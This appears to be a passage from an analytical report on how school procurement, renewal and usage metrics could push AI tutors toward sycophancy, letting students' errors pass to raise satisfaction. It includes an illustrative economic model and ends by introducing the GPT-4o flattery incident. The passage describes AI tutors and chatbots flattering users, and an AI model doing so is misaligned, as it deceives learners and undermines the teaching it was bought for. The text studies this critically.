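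Real markets are rarely this bad. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that experts may stay honest to protect their reputation or to keep customers who will need them again, and the buyer of an AI tutor decides every year or so whether to renew.

Knowledgeable customers also seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. Doctors may differ from their patients in other ways, but surgeons can also recognise a colleague and may recommend fewer unnecessary operations. A vendor that supplies one tutor to a whole district can't as easily give a more careful version only to the children of maths teachers, so complaints from a few expert parents might improve the tutor for every student.

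### Paying for what is easy to count

Renewal can also give a vendor the wrong incentive if the purchaser bases it on the wrong measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was on the test.

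Holmstrom and Milgrom show how the opponents could be right. Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills and t₂ on creative thinking, and how tired the teacher gets depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. For each hour's worth of results, the school pays α₁ in basic skills and α₂ in creative thinking. A teacher who cares only about pay therefore spends every hour on whichever task has the higher rate. If nobody can measure creative thinking, α₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for basic skills draws all the paid effort towards them.

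The school may do best to reduce the bonus, or to drop it and pay a fixed salary. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. Reducing or dropping the bonus only works if teachers will still do a decent job, and many will.

A vendor's engineers face a similar choice. They can spend a week making the tutor's encouragement more appealing, which will raise scores on the next satisfaction survey, or improving how well it catches mistakes in half-right algebra, which may have no visible effect before renewal. If the purchaser renews based on satisfaction, they will spend the week on encouragement. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, a district that cannot measure learning might do better to sign a longer contract at a fixed price and stop rewarding popularity. I would trust that arrangement more with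 a vendor that cares about teaching well than with one that would use the security to cut costs.

Satisfaction and usage are inadequate guides to learning, even though students who like a tutor and use it a lot may well learn more. An Education Next essay on Holmström's work illustrates the problem with test preparation. If every school gives up three weeks to it, scores will still closely track real differences in achievement between schools, but every school will have lost three weeks. Similarly, minutes of use could track learning quite well across students, and a vendor paid by the minute could still pad every session.

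### The model

A small model can combine these ideas. It is an illustration made for this text, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The vendor chooses a, the share of a student's errors that the tutor lets pass. At a = 0 the tutor corrects everything, and at a = 1 it corrects nothing. This measures sycophancy and leaves out the rest of agreeableness. Satisfaction depends on a as follows:

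satisfaction = s·a − (k/2)·a²

Here s is how much people like the first bit of leniency, and k is how quickly they tire of it as the tutor begins to look useless. Satisfaction peaks at a = s/k. Meanwhile the student loses some learning:

learning loss = d·a

where d is the loss from a tutor that corrects nothing at all.

The purchaser cares about both, and gives learning a weight of ρ relative to satisfaction. But the purchaser sees only a share λ of the learning loss, where λ is the visibility of learning. A vendor that wants the renewal will make the tutor look as good as possible to the purchaser, which means choosing a to maximise

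s·a − (k/2)·a² − ρλd·a

Letting slightly more errors pass changes satisfaction at the rate s − k·a and adds to the visible loss at the rate ρλd. The vendor stops where the two are equal:

a\* = (s − ρλd)/k

If this comes out below 0 the vendor chooses 0, and if it comes out above 1 the vendor chooses 1.

The student bears the whole loss, seen or unseen. If v is the true value of learning relative to satisfaction, the best choice for the learner is (s − vd)/k. When neither choice hits a limit, the vendor lets too many errors pass by

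gap = (v − ρλ)·d/k

Suppose s = 0.6, k = 1, d = 0.5, v = 1 and ρ = 1, so that the purchaser values learning as much as they should. The learner then does best if the tutor leaves 10% of errors (0.1) uncorrected, or two a week for a student who makes 20.

| Visibility of learning (λ) | Share of errors the vendor lets pass | Satisfaction | Learning loss | Value to the learner (satisfaction minus loss) |
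|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.300 | −0.120 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.250 | −0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.149 | 0.175 | −0.026 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

At λ = 0.2, the vendor lets ten of the 20 errors pass. At λ = 0.8 it would let four pass.

Even when the purchaser sees no learning at all, the vendor stops at 0.6 rather than 1, because beyond 0.6 people start to find the tutor useless and satisfaction falls. How much this protects real students depends on where their satisfaction peaks, which is an empirical question.

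Near the peak, correcting a few more errors barely lowers satisfaction. Going from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.005 and saves ten times as much learning. This is why early gains in visibility help the learner most. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 improves the learner's position by 0.045, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.005. If real satisfaction also flattens out near its peak, a purchaser with no information about learning should benefit from even a crude test, and there is little reason to spend much on perfecting information that is already good.

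The formula multiplies how much the buyer cares about learning (ρ) by how much of it the buyer can see (λ). An adult learner who cares fully about learning but sees a fifth of it (ρ = 1, λ = 0.2) gets a tutor that lets half the errors pass. So does a district that sees everything but cares a fifth as much as it should (ρ = 0.2, λ = 1). Better tests would help the adult a great deal, but they wouldn't help the district, which can already see how much its students learn.

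When both problems occur, fixing only one achieves little. With ρ = 0.2, raising visibility from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the vendor only from 0.58 to 0.52. Contracts that make learning more visible therefore do little unless the purchaser acts on what they see.

The vendor corrects every error only if ρλd ≥ s, meaning that the loss from the first uncorrected error, multiplied by the share the purchaser sees and the weight the purchaser gives to learning, is at least as large as the pleasure of being let off. With these numbers and ρ = 1, visibility λ would have to be at least 1.2, but it cannot exceed 1. A purchaser who sees the whole loss would have to give learning a weight of at least 1.2, and one who sees a fifth of it would have to give learning a weight of at least 6.

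Some teachers will object that a student's pleasure at being wrongly told they are right should count for nothing, so the learner's best should be zero. The model allows for this, since any v of 1.2 or more puts the learner's best at zero. The vendor's choice doesn't depend on v, so it stays the same and the gap grows. Conversely, a purchaser focused heavily on test scores could have ρλ greater than v and get a tutor that corrects more than is good for the student.

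### What the model leaves out

The model omits price and the cost of correcting errors. Suppose that correcting every error costs the vendor 0.1, in the same units as satisfaction, and that correcting half of them costs half as much. Leniency then saves money, and the vendor's chosen leniency becomes (s + 0.1 − ρλd)/k. With no visibility, the vendor chooses 0.7, which is higher than the level that maximizes satisfaction. A purchaser willing to pay more for careful checking could offset this, but only if they could tell whether they were getting it.

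The model has only one vendor, and competition could either increase or reduce correction. Free chatbots make it riskier to correct students. But a rival that could prove its students learned more would in effect raise λ for other vendors. Without such proof, the pessimistic case in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory is more likely, in which competition lowers prices without increasing correction.

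Students also differ in how much they mind correction. Suppose half of them have s = 0.4 and the other half, who mind it more, have s = 0.8. A tutor that treats everyone alike would still let half the errors pass at λ = 0.2. A tutor that adapted to each student would let 30% pass for the less sensitive half and 70% for the more sensitive half. So personalisation, which vendors usually present as an advantage, could concentrate the flattery on the students who mind correction most. The model also treats the purchaser's satisfaction and the student's as the same, though a parent and a fourteen-year-old may well disagree about what makes a good homework session.

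The model leaves out the fact that students learn only if they keep using the tutor, and this omission could change its answer more than any other. Suppose that learning is proportional to the errors a tutor corrects. A tutor that corrects everything and keeps 90 students out of 100 then teaches as much in total as one that lets a tenth of the errors pass and keeps all 100. That much leniency would increase total learning only if full correction drove away more than ten students. This could happen in a class of discouraged fourteen-year-olds, and the level of leniency best for learners would then be higher than the model suggests. But a vendor would need to check whether kinder correction could have kept the same students before treating this as a reason to let errors pass.

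## What gets a tutor bought by a school district

A school district takes months to buy a tutor. It typically identifies a need, searches for products, sees a demonstration, runs a pilot, reviews privacy and security, and then signs a contract. Different people judge the product at each step, whereas the model assumed one buyer making one decision. Few of these people ever see the tutor respond to a student who is wrong.

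Two American studies describe how schools and districts buy educational products, though neither is about AI tutors. For *From the Market to the Classroom* (2019), Morrison, Ross and Cheung surveyed 288 people from 54 districts and 47 people from companies that sell to schools, and interviewed 53 people in depth. The LEARN Network, a federally funded project at the research institute SRI, later surveyed national samples of 1,036 principals and 208 district leaders. In *Leveraging Evidence to Procure Educational Products That Work*, Smith, Benge and colleagues report the principals' answers and say the district leaders' were similar. The principals answered in spring 2023 (RAND, *SRI Procurement Survey, Spring 2023*), when hardly any schools had an AI tutor.

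### From a need to a shortlist

Sumner County in Tennessee became interested in AI because its middle school reading scores had stopped rising. The superintendent told Sequeira that the district wanted to know whether AI could give students immediate feedback and show teachers where students were struggling. At this stage, administrators and principals judge the need from students' results, since there is no tutor to evaluate yet.

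Many districts seem to choose a product without first identifying a need. Of the 43 district staff whom Morrison and colleagues interviewed, only nine mentioned identifying a need first, and just two of those described checking achievement data. Most started with a product they had found through a colleague, a teacher or their own searching. In the LEARN survey, by contrast, 62% of principals said a review of student outcomes had prompted them to buy supplementary materials, the category most tutors fall into. But they were choosing from a list of reasons, which makes it easy to pick the respectable ones.

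The need a district wants to meet may also have little to do with learning. It may want to save teachers time, which a tutor can do whether or not it corrects students. In CoSN's 2026 survey, 74% of technology leaders saw potential for AI to improve productivity, while 46% saw potential for tutoring. The Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research group, interviewed more than 50 people in and around education technology for *Getting Beyond the Lightbulb Stage* and concluded that districts mostly ask how AI can make teachers more productive today.

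During the search, the principals relied most on other leaders in their district and on people who would use the product, such as teachers. Yet teachers helped identify candidate products in only a third of schools. EdWeek Market Brief's *4 in 10 Educators Lack a Voice in Choosing Ed Tech* reports a survey in which 41% of teachers said they were never or almost never involved in choosing the tools they use. The survey reached about 1,000 educators, 878 of them teachers, who received a stipend and answered questions about maths tools, so it may not represent teachers generally.

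EdWeek Market Brief's *Teachers’ Word Carries Weight in Choosing Products, Survey Finds* describes another survey, which found that 94% of educators turn to teachers for input on classroom technology. Both results can be true because a district can consult a few trusted teachers and leave out the rest.

In Morrison and colleagues' interviews, recommendations from other districts came up more often than research (14 mentions against 11). One business officer was wary of them because a company will always offer "someone who's fallen madly in love with me" as a reference. Even an impartial colleague in the next district can mainly report whether students logged in and teachers complained. Unless that district measured learning, a buyer can learn little from its recommendation about the mistakes the tutor missed.

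### The evidence vendors offer

EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) found outside evidence on AI features for only one of ten providers, a group of four large publishers, three mid-sized ones and three digital-first companies. Nearly all of them used some version of "trusted by teachers", and in almost every case EdReports could not work out how they had measured that trust. Some cited research on an older product on the page advertising its new AI feature. EdReports looked only at public material, so a vendor with good unpublished studies would have come out badly.

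None of the companies with tutoring or writing products clearly named the underlying model on its website. A tutor starts out about as agreeable as the model it is built on, but a buyer who doesn't know the model can't look up how it behaves when a student argues with it. The Center for Democracy and Technology scored more than 100 education technology companies on how openly they describe their AI, and the average was 4 out of 16, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council.

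Districts ask vendors for evidence. Fullerton and Miller (2023), in *The Challenge of Execution*, interviewed 16 leaders of large districts and read the studies that vendors had sent them. The vendors shared only positive findings, and some of the studies measured only teacher or family satisfaction. A vendor that wins a contract with such a study is being paid for a product that people like, whether or not students learned from it.

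The US Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA) requires schools to spend certain federal funds on evidence-backed programmes, and it defines four tiers of evidence. The table lists these tiers alongside the results of Instructure's *As AI and Screen Time Scrutiny Rise* (2026), a review of 150 widely used classroom tools. The percentages cover only the tools made for education.

| Tier | What a product needs | Tools with this as their best evidence |
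|---|---|---|
| I (strong) | A well-designed randomised experiment with a significant positive result | 2% |
| II (moderate) | The same result from comparing similar groups without random assignment | 5% |
| III (promising) | A positive correlation, after statistical controls for who chose to use the product | 14% |
| IV (rationale) | A research-based reason to expect a benefit, and a study planned or under way | 19% |
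| None | | 60% |

A Tier IV product doesn't need to have shown any results, according to Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence*. Only 21% of the education tools had a positive finding to support them. Among the general consumer tools that schools use, just 2% had evidence at any tier.

Instructure would gain if districts demanded more evidence. It sells Canvas, a platform for running courses, and its press release promotes Canvas as the only such platform with Tier III research. The web page for its full report, *How to Choose Safe and Effective Classroom Technology* (2026), also advertises "Evidence as a Service". However, Instructure counted only studies that outside reviewers had verified, so its interests probably affected the presentation more than the numbers.

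A buyer would still learn little from a high tier about how a tutor handles mistakes. The tier means students learned more on average with the version researchers tested. Brookings' *AI Is Rapidly Changing Education and Research Needs to Keep Up* observes that randomised trials assume a stable product, but developers of AI tools keep changing the models and prompts. A tutor could earn Tier I with one model and run on a more agreeable one by the time a district buys it.

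### The demonstration

Administrators usually watch a vendor's demonstration, sometimes with a committee of teaching and technology staff who score the product. The vendor picks the problem and plays the student. One vendor told Morrison and colleagues that it was "impossible really to sell without a demo". Eight of the ten vendors they interviewed said that features such as ease of use and compatibility with a district's existing systems set their product apart. Two mentioned evidence or pilots.

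Buyers at a sales demonstration may well see the tutor correct a wrong answer, but they probably won't see what it does when the student objects, because the salesperson has no reason to spend the meeting arguing with it. A tutor that would back down therefore looks the same as one that would hold firm, and it probably looks better if it is also warmer and quicker to finish. This is an inference from what demonstrations contain, as no study seems to have tested whether buyers prefer the more agreeable tutor.

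### The pilot

District staff trust pilots more than any other source of information. In Morrison and colleagues' survey, 92% said their district relied on them at least moderately. The usual pilot was an informal trial with a few teachers that lasted less than two months, and only three interviewees mentioned collecting data on achievement or effectiveness. Six of the ten vendors described pilots as more like demonstrations, and several offered teachers free trials to market to the whole school or district.

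Teachers do most of the evaluation at this step. In the LEARN survey, 51% of principals said teachers had helped to evaluate a recent purchase, 14% said district research staff had, and 4% said outside researchers had. Teachers could read the conversations and look for mistakes the tutor missed, but a teacher with 25 students and a new product to learn is unlikely to read many.

The district leaders in Fullerton and Miller's interviews mainly used pilots to find out whether a product was easy to use and whether teachers liked it. Some used the word "pilot" for the first stage of rolling out a product they had already chosen.

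Even a district that measured learning would struggle to see much in a pilot of this size. Suppose three classes of 25 use the tutor and three similar classes do without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the district needs a true difference of about

2.8 × √(2/75) ≈ 0.46

standard deviations, or 7 points on a test where the standard deviation is 15. Few classroom products achieve that in a year, let alone in two months. The formula also treats every student as independent, although classmates share a teacher, which makes the real threshold higher. A test beforehand would lower it. In the model's terms, visibility (λ) after an ordinary pilot is close to zero.

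Students may complain in the first week that a correcting tutor keeps sending them back to redo things, but the benefits of correction appear in a test after the pilot has ended. A flattering tutor may draw no complaints, if students notice as little as those in Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment did. A short pilot should therefore favour the flattering tutor. This too is inference, because nobody has run matching pilots of the two kinds of tutor to see which the district buys.

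A little evidence points the other way. *Districts Struggle to Judge Ed-Tech Pilot Projects* (Cavanagh, 2015) describes a study by the nonprofit Digital Promise of pilots in six districts. In one district, students testing a robotics platform said early on that they wanted it to challenge them more. The researchers found their comments "surprisingly mature". Students like these might see through a tutor that praises everything, but the six districts rarely collected students' opinions formally.

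Some districts run better pilots. Sumner County tried Coursemojo, an AI tool for teaching literacy, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, leaving the other half for comparison. One technology director told Morrison and colleagues about making companies run free pilots for six or eight months, then questioning the principals and teachers without the vendor present.

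However, districts typically settle the next year's budget early in the spring, before state test results arrive in the summer. Fullerton and Miller therefore conclude that findings must be ready by early December to affect the budget. A few of the districts in the Digital Promise study avoided the wait for state results by writing their own tests.

### The privacy review and the checklists

Lawyers and technology staff then review the tutor's privacy and security. The vendor typically signs a data agreement and fills in a security questionnaire. The reviewers work from documents and can approve a tutor without seeing it talk to a student.

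Districts are also more likely to require information from vendors about safety than about evidence. In CoSN's survey, 55% required information about safety and 41% about whether a product's design rests on evidence, while 31% required nothing on any of the survey's five qualities. Respondents rated evidence as the hardest of the five to achieve.

Outside help for districts has also shifted towards safety. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential. According to EdReports, it paused those ratings in January 2026 to focus on the risks of AI products.

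Several organisations have published checklists for districts. The newest is a guide from the EdTech Quality Collaborative, a group of six education organisations that includes CoSN. It is built around the five qualities that Digital Promise's *EdTech Quality Collaborative* lists: safe, evidence-based, inclusive, usable and interoperable. Its templates include a vendor checklist, a rubric for evidence and a planner for pilots, according to EdTech Magazine's *New Ed Tech Procurement Guide Simplifies Purchasing* (2026). Bellwether (2026), an education nonprofit, has publicised another set of questions for district leaders. The table compares these with the questions in Instructure's report and with two districts' reviews, as Sequeira describes them.

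| Checklist or review | Main concerns | Closest it comes to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Privacy, security, no training of AI on student data, clear explanations for families | Vendors must disclose what their AI can do |
| Allentown, Pennsylvania | Student safety, data security | The district owns all chat logs, so its staff could read them |
| EdTech Quality Collaborative | The five qualities above | Rubric for evidence, planner for pilots |
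| Instructure | Intended outcome, evidence, time, data, ease of use, reporting | Evidence that the tool improves the intended outcome |
| Bellwether | Learning outcomes, sound teaching, plain explanations | Whether the tool supports "productive struggle" |

None of these published descriptions includes a question about what a tool does when a student is wrong or insists on being right. Bellwether's question about productive struggle comes closest, but a tutor could satisfy it by withholding answers, without correcting any mistakes.

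One criterion could count against tutors that correct students. According to CAST's *EdTech Quality Collaborative Launches New Guide to Help School Districts Streamline Procurement*, a usable product should "minimize cognitive load for both students and teachers". That presumably refers to confusing menus, but a hurried reviewer might mark down a tutor that makes students rethink their algebra.

A district could easily add a question about how a tutor handles wrong answers to its evaluation. In an afternoon, a member of the curriculum staff could type in twenty common mistakes, argue with each correction and read the replies. This check needs no test results and would catch a tutor that gives in easily, though it would not show how much students learn.

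### The contract

Senior people make the final decision based on what others tell them. In the LEARN survey, 67% of principals said the district's curriculum director helped make the final selection, 62% said principals did, and 60% said the superintendent did. These decision-makers may see a price, some teachers' opinions and the lawyers' approval, but probably no transcripts of tutoring sessions.

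If a superintendent already favours a product, evidence may not matter much. One leader told Fullerton and Miller that senior people often decide from anecdotes or their own experience, and that this "doesn't necessarily get questioned". A respondent to CoSN's survey complained of still seeing cases where "a supervisor or director purchased a technology and did not do any research". Few contracts make up for this by tying part of the price to students' results. In a survey Education Week reported in 2025, only one in ten respondents said their district had used an outcomes-based contract.

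The Los Angeles school district hired a company called AllHere to build a custom chatbot named Ed, at a cost of up to $6 million over five years. Ed did not yet exist, so no school could have tested whether it helped anyone learn before the district hired the company. When the district unveiled Ed in March 2024, its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", according to Education Week (2024).

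The district had paid AllHere $3 million when it stopped working with the company about three months after the launch, Fortune (2026) reports. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, and in November prosecutors charged its founder with fraud. The founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Education Week (2026). Carvalho resigned in June 2026 during an FBI investigation apparently linked to the contract, and denies wrongdoing, CalMatters (2026) reports. Prosecutors had not charged him at that point.

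These accounts contain no evidence that Ed flattered students. It was more a general assistant than a tutor, meant to answer families' questions on topics such as grades and upcoming tests, and the district switched it off as the company collapsed. But the district had committed millions of dollars to a promise about learning that nobody could yet check.

### Free and bundled products

A district that already uses an office software suite with built-in AI may be able to turn on that AI for students without a search, a demonstration or a pilot. More than half of the districts in CoSN's survey had AI initiatives built on office suites, such as those with Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. The share with stand-alone AI tools for teachers fell from 30% to 23% in a year. A company selling a tutor that corrects students better must persuade such a district to pay for something it already seems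 to have.

Tutoring products are especially likely to escape scrutiny. EdReports found that they and translation products were the least likely to go through a standard adoption process, and that they are often free. Students may find them on their own. Erin Mote, who heads InnovateEDU, the nonprofit that worked with Instructure on its review, complained in testimony to the US Senate that school systems were rushing to adopt consumer-grade AI tools "simply because they are cheap". Chicago has responded by blocking its network's access to AI products it hasn't approved.

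When a tutor is free or bundled, fewer people have a reason to check how it treats mistakes, and the district has less power to demand changes. Such a tutor isn't necessarily more sycophantic than one the district pays for, since both may run on the same model.

### In defence of the buyers

District staff have good reasons for asking about privacy and ease of use first. A leak of children's data harms them however well the tutor teaches, and in Los Angeles a whistleblower raised concerns about how AllHere handled student data. Ease of use matters because students can't learn from a product they don't use. Apfel reports on two randomised trials in which about 350 primary school students made little use of an AI reading tutor, even though their districts had set time aside for it. Fullerton and Miller's interviewees cared whether a product worked, but thought they couldn't find out until teachers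 and students were using it properly.

Much of the evidence that districts are blamed for ignoring didn't exist. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies with strong causal evidence on AI in education, but no high-quality studies that measured effects on students in American schools. The review covered research published up to September 2025, according to a later update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, so newer trials may have begun to fill the gap.

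Districts could produce more of this evidence themselves, but doing so is politically risky. Only half of Fullerton and Miller's 16 leaders thought they could use a lottery to decide who got a product first. One explained that if such a trial succeeds, parents ask why their children had to wait, and if it fails, they ask why the district wasted their children's time. Another said that collecting the evidence districts need was the researchers' job, but didn't want them to do it "on us."

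## How usage and renewal figures steer the product

A district that didn't measure learning before buying a tutor probably won't have measured it by the time the contract comes up for renewal. It will have plenty of usage figures, because the vendor's software automatically counts log-ins, minutes, messages and returning students. These are often the best information either side has, so a vendor that wants the renewal will try to improve them.

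Suppose a vendor's product team notices that students often leave after the tutor rejects an answer. A designer suggests opening every correction with praise. The team runs an A/B test, randomly assigning students to a version with the praise or one without. More of the students who get the praise return the next day, so the team keeps it. In later tests, more students also return when the tutor shows the solution after one failed attempt instead of asking another question, and when it calls a wrong answer "nearly there" and moves on to the next problem. The team could defend each change as kindness to discouraged students. After a year of such changes, the tutor lets far more mistakes pass, although nobody at the company proposed flattering students.

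In the model of split incentives, the vendor deliberately chose how many errors to let pass. A vendor that wants students to learn but is guided by usage and renewal figures can reach the same result by accident, though only if students return more often to a tutor that goes easy on them. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, more adults quit when they saw the most informative examples, but that was one short task.

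### What a district sees at renewal

Administrators usually track a product through a dashboard. Khan Academy's dashboard, which it redesigned with its pilot districts, shows usage and progress by week, teacher, school or class. Progress through a vendor's exercises is a better measure of learning than log-in counts, but it still depends on how the vendor marks the work.

Many districts also pay for licences that nobody opens. Digital Promise's *Beyond the Screen Time Debate* estimates that 65% of education technology licences go completely unused, wasting more than $5.6 billion a year in the United States. Digital Promise is promoting its own purchasing framework, and the estimate covers software of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to AI tutors. A finance officer can calculate the cost per licence used without any test scores. If a district buys 1,000 licences at $10 each and students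 use 350 of them, each licence in use has cost about $29.

Nobody seems to have measured how much weight districts give to such figures when they renew contracts. Some districts now write usage requirements into their contracts. Digital Promise reports that usage is 10 to 14 times the usual level where contracts set explicit targets and track usage.

Cancelling a product that nobody opens makes sense. Usage is a much worse guide for choosing between two tutors that students do open, since longer sessions may just contain more padding.

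### How little students use these products

Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem*, published in Education Next, describes how few students use maths software as much as recommended. Researchers at Khan Academy studied its maths practice in 99 districts. Students who used it for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week gained 0.26 standard deviations, equivalent to several months of extra schooling, but only 4.7% of students used it that much. Studies of three competing maths programs reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations for students who used them as recommended, and similarly few did. Motivated students are more likely to practise, so the software may not have caused all of these gains.

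AI tutors have had the same problem. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for the two AI reading-tutor trials that Apfel reported, in which some pupils worked alone and some with a human helper. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where low-performing students had daily remedial maths sessions. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* gives a figure for all students with access to Khanmigo.

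| Product and students | How much they used it |
|---|---|
| Khan Academy maths practice, 99 districts | 4.7% practised for the recommended 30 minutes a week |
| AI reading tutor after school, pupils working alone | 61% ever used it; the average was 2.2 minutes a week, against 30 recommended |
| AI reading tutor during school, pupils working alone | 53% ever used it; the average was 5.2 minutes a week |
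| Khanmigo, Tennessee trial | 96% tried it; the median student messaged it on a third of practice days, and in 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake |
| Khanmigo, all students with access | About 15% engage with it |

In the reading trials, the pupils who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education, so those who probably needed the practice most got the least. Human helpers increased use of the tutor by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, but reading scores did not improve.

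A vendor can make the same product look popular or neglected depending on what it counts. To its credit, Khan Academy published both kinds of figure for Khanmigo in one blog post: students have had over 108 million interactions with it since 2023, but only around 15% of students with access engage with it.

Results also depend on which students are counted. *One Click Away* reports that, in the Tennessee trial, being assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised a year's maths scores by roughly 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. For students who took part actively all year, the estimated gain was 0.14, which Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. A district whose students take part about as much as Tennessee's did should expect the lower range, although the higher figure comes from a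 randomised trial and is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of keen students with the rest. The chatbot may have contributed little to either result, since the gains resembled those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

### Honest reasons to want students back

Low use gives vendors a legitimate reason to work on engagement. Holt cites solid evidence that how much students practice directly affects how much they learn. Low use also makes a tutor hard to evaluate. Robinson pointed out in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that students in the disappointing reading trials never got close to the necessary amount of use, so the results don't necessarily mean that AI tutoring fails.

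Some changes that increase use also help students learn. Education Next describes a seventh-grader who clicked on each possible answer because they didn't understand a question about how to "isolate the variable". The program had no way to look up the term. Another program counted watching an explanatory video as taking a hint and deducted points, so few students watched. A vendor could fix both problems without making its software more lenient.

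Khan Academy's redesign similarly makes Khanmigo more visible while students work on problems and has it offer help before they ask. Chalkbeat also reports a second experiment in the same Tennessee district, in which a chatbot appeared without prompting and students had to answer correctly before moving on. They worked more slowly but more accurately, and a week later, without AI, they did slightly better than a control group. So a tutor can require correct answers and still get students to use it, at least in a tightly controlled setting.

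Outside such a setting, giving students what they ask for may be easier. According to Chalkbeat, many students in the Khanmigo trial sent off-topic messages or tried to talk the tutor into revealing the answer. If the tutor gave in, more of these students would probably return the next day, and the dashboard would record this as better engagement.

### What Duolingo counts

Companies that sell to consumers learn much sooner than those that sell to districts whether customers will keep using a product. A subscriber can cancel without a committee's approval, and a free user can stop opening the app. Duolingo, best known for its language-learning app, shows how such a business measures itself, because it is publicly traded and publishes its figures. Most of its lessons are short exercises, though some subscribers can also practise conversation in video calls with an AI character.

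The shareholder letter in Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) leads with 52.7 million daily users and 12.2 million paid subscribers at the end of 2025, followed by six financial figures. None of these figures measures learning. The letter's highlights do not list cancellations separately, since subscribers who leave drop out of the total. Duolingo promises in the letter to teach better, but its numerical goal is 100 million daily users in 2028.

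Much of the product work goes into building habits. Duolingo's streaks count how many days in a row someone has practised. In Metacast's *Behind the product*, Jackson Shuttleworth, who heads Duolingo's retention team, calls getting users to return the next day the biggest problem to solve, and mentions more than 600 experiments in four years. By the third quarter of 2026, Duolingo had 64.9 million daily users. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company had set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus that depends on daily-user growth.

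In *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, Sanders (2026) reports that the company now runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, which its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, says have mainly improved retention. Duolingo (2025) describes the method in its published staff handbook: "When a small change improves metrics, we make more changes like that." It also warns staff against fixating on numbers and asks them to trust their intuition and expertise on learning outcomes, which it calls "notoriously tricky to measure". Frequent experiments can therefore keep improving retention, while learning depends more on staff arguing for it.

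Some product changes also raise revenue sooner than others. In a letter to shareholders, Duolingo (2025) explained that changes which persuade more people to subscribe affect its finances immediately. Growth in users takes longer, and better teaching takes longest, because it first has to attract users who then subscribe.

Duolingo has sometimes gone against its own metrics. In 2022 it began requiring learners to complete every lesson in order, so they could no longer race through easy ones to keep a streak. Daily users and revenue did not immediately improve, but Duolingo kept the change because it thought people would learn more. It also limits notifications, even though sending more would raise daily use for a while. It decided to give up more than $50 million of 2026 bookings by making the free version less annoying, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because one of the main aims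 was to gain daily users.

Nothing in these documents suggests that Duolingo flatters its learners. Exercises with set answers leave little room for flattery, but open conversations, such as Duolingo's AI video calls, leave more. Sanders reports that the cost of a call has fallen from about $0.30 to well under a cent, and that Duolingo is moving the feature to a cheaper subscription with about ten times as many users. If the company tunes these calls mainly for retention, it will need another way to notice when the AI character lets too many mistakes pass.

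### A test that sees the gain and misses the loss

An invented example shows how hard that is. A vendor tests two versions of a maths tutor on 10,000 students each. The strict version corrects every mistake, while the lenient one lets some small mistakes pass. A week later, 40% of students with the strict version have come back, and 42% of those with the lenient one. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, the team compares it with its standard error, the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce:

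√(0.42 × 0.58 / 10,000 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0070

The gap of 0.02 is about 2.9 standard errors, comfortably above the usual threshold of roughly 2, so the lenient version wins.

Suppose the lenient version also lowers scores on a later maths test by 0.03 standard deviations. That is the average for everyone who received it, including those it brought back, so it already allows for their extra practice. But the vendor can link test scores to only 500 students per version, perhaps because few schools share them. The standard error for learning, in standard deviations of test scores, is

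√(2 / 500) ≈ 0.063

and the loss is only about half of that. If the vendor ran this test 100 times, it would find a statistically significant loss in about seven of them. In about 32, the lenient version would seem to teach better than the strict one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the vendor would need linked scores for about

2 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 17,400

students per version, more than were in the test to begin with.

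A single loss of 0.03 standard deviations hardly matters, but if the team makes ten such changes in a year and the losses add up, students lose 0.3, more than the 0.26 that Khan Academy's most diligent users gained. The vendor could catch this at fairly little expense by leaving some students on the original version all year. With 500 linked scores from that group and 500 from students on the latest version, the accumulated loss would be nearly five standard errors.

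Another remedy is to measure learning in a way that doesn't depend on schools. Khan Academy uses its own exercises to measure whether students answer the next item correctly. This measure is available for far more students than linked test scores, but it can't show what they remember later.

### How ratings made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT, a general chatbot, in April 2025. Most of the people affected were presumably adults using it for things other than school, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the mistake happened.

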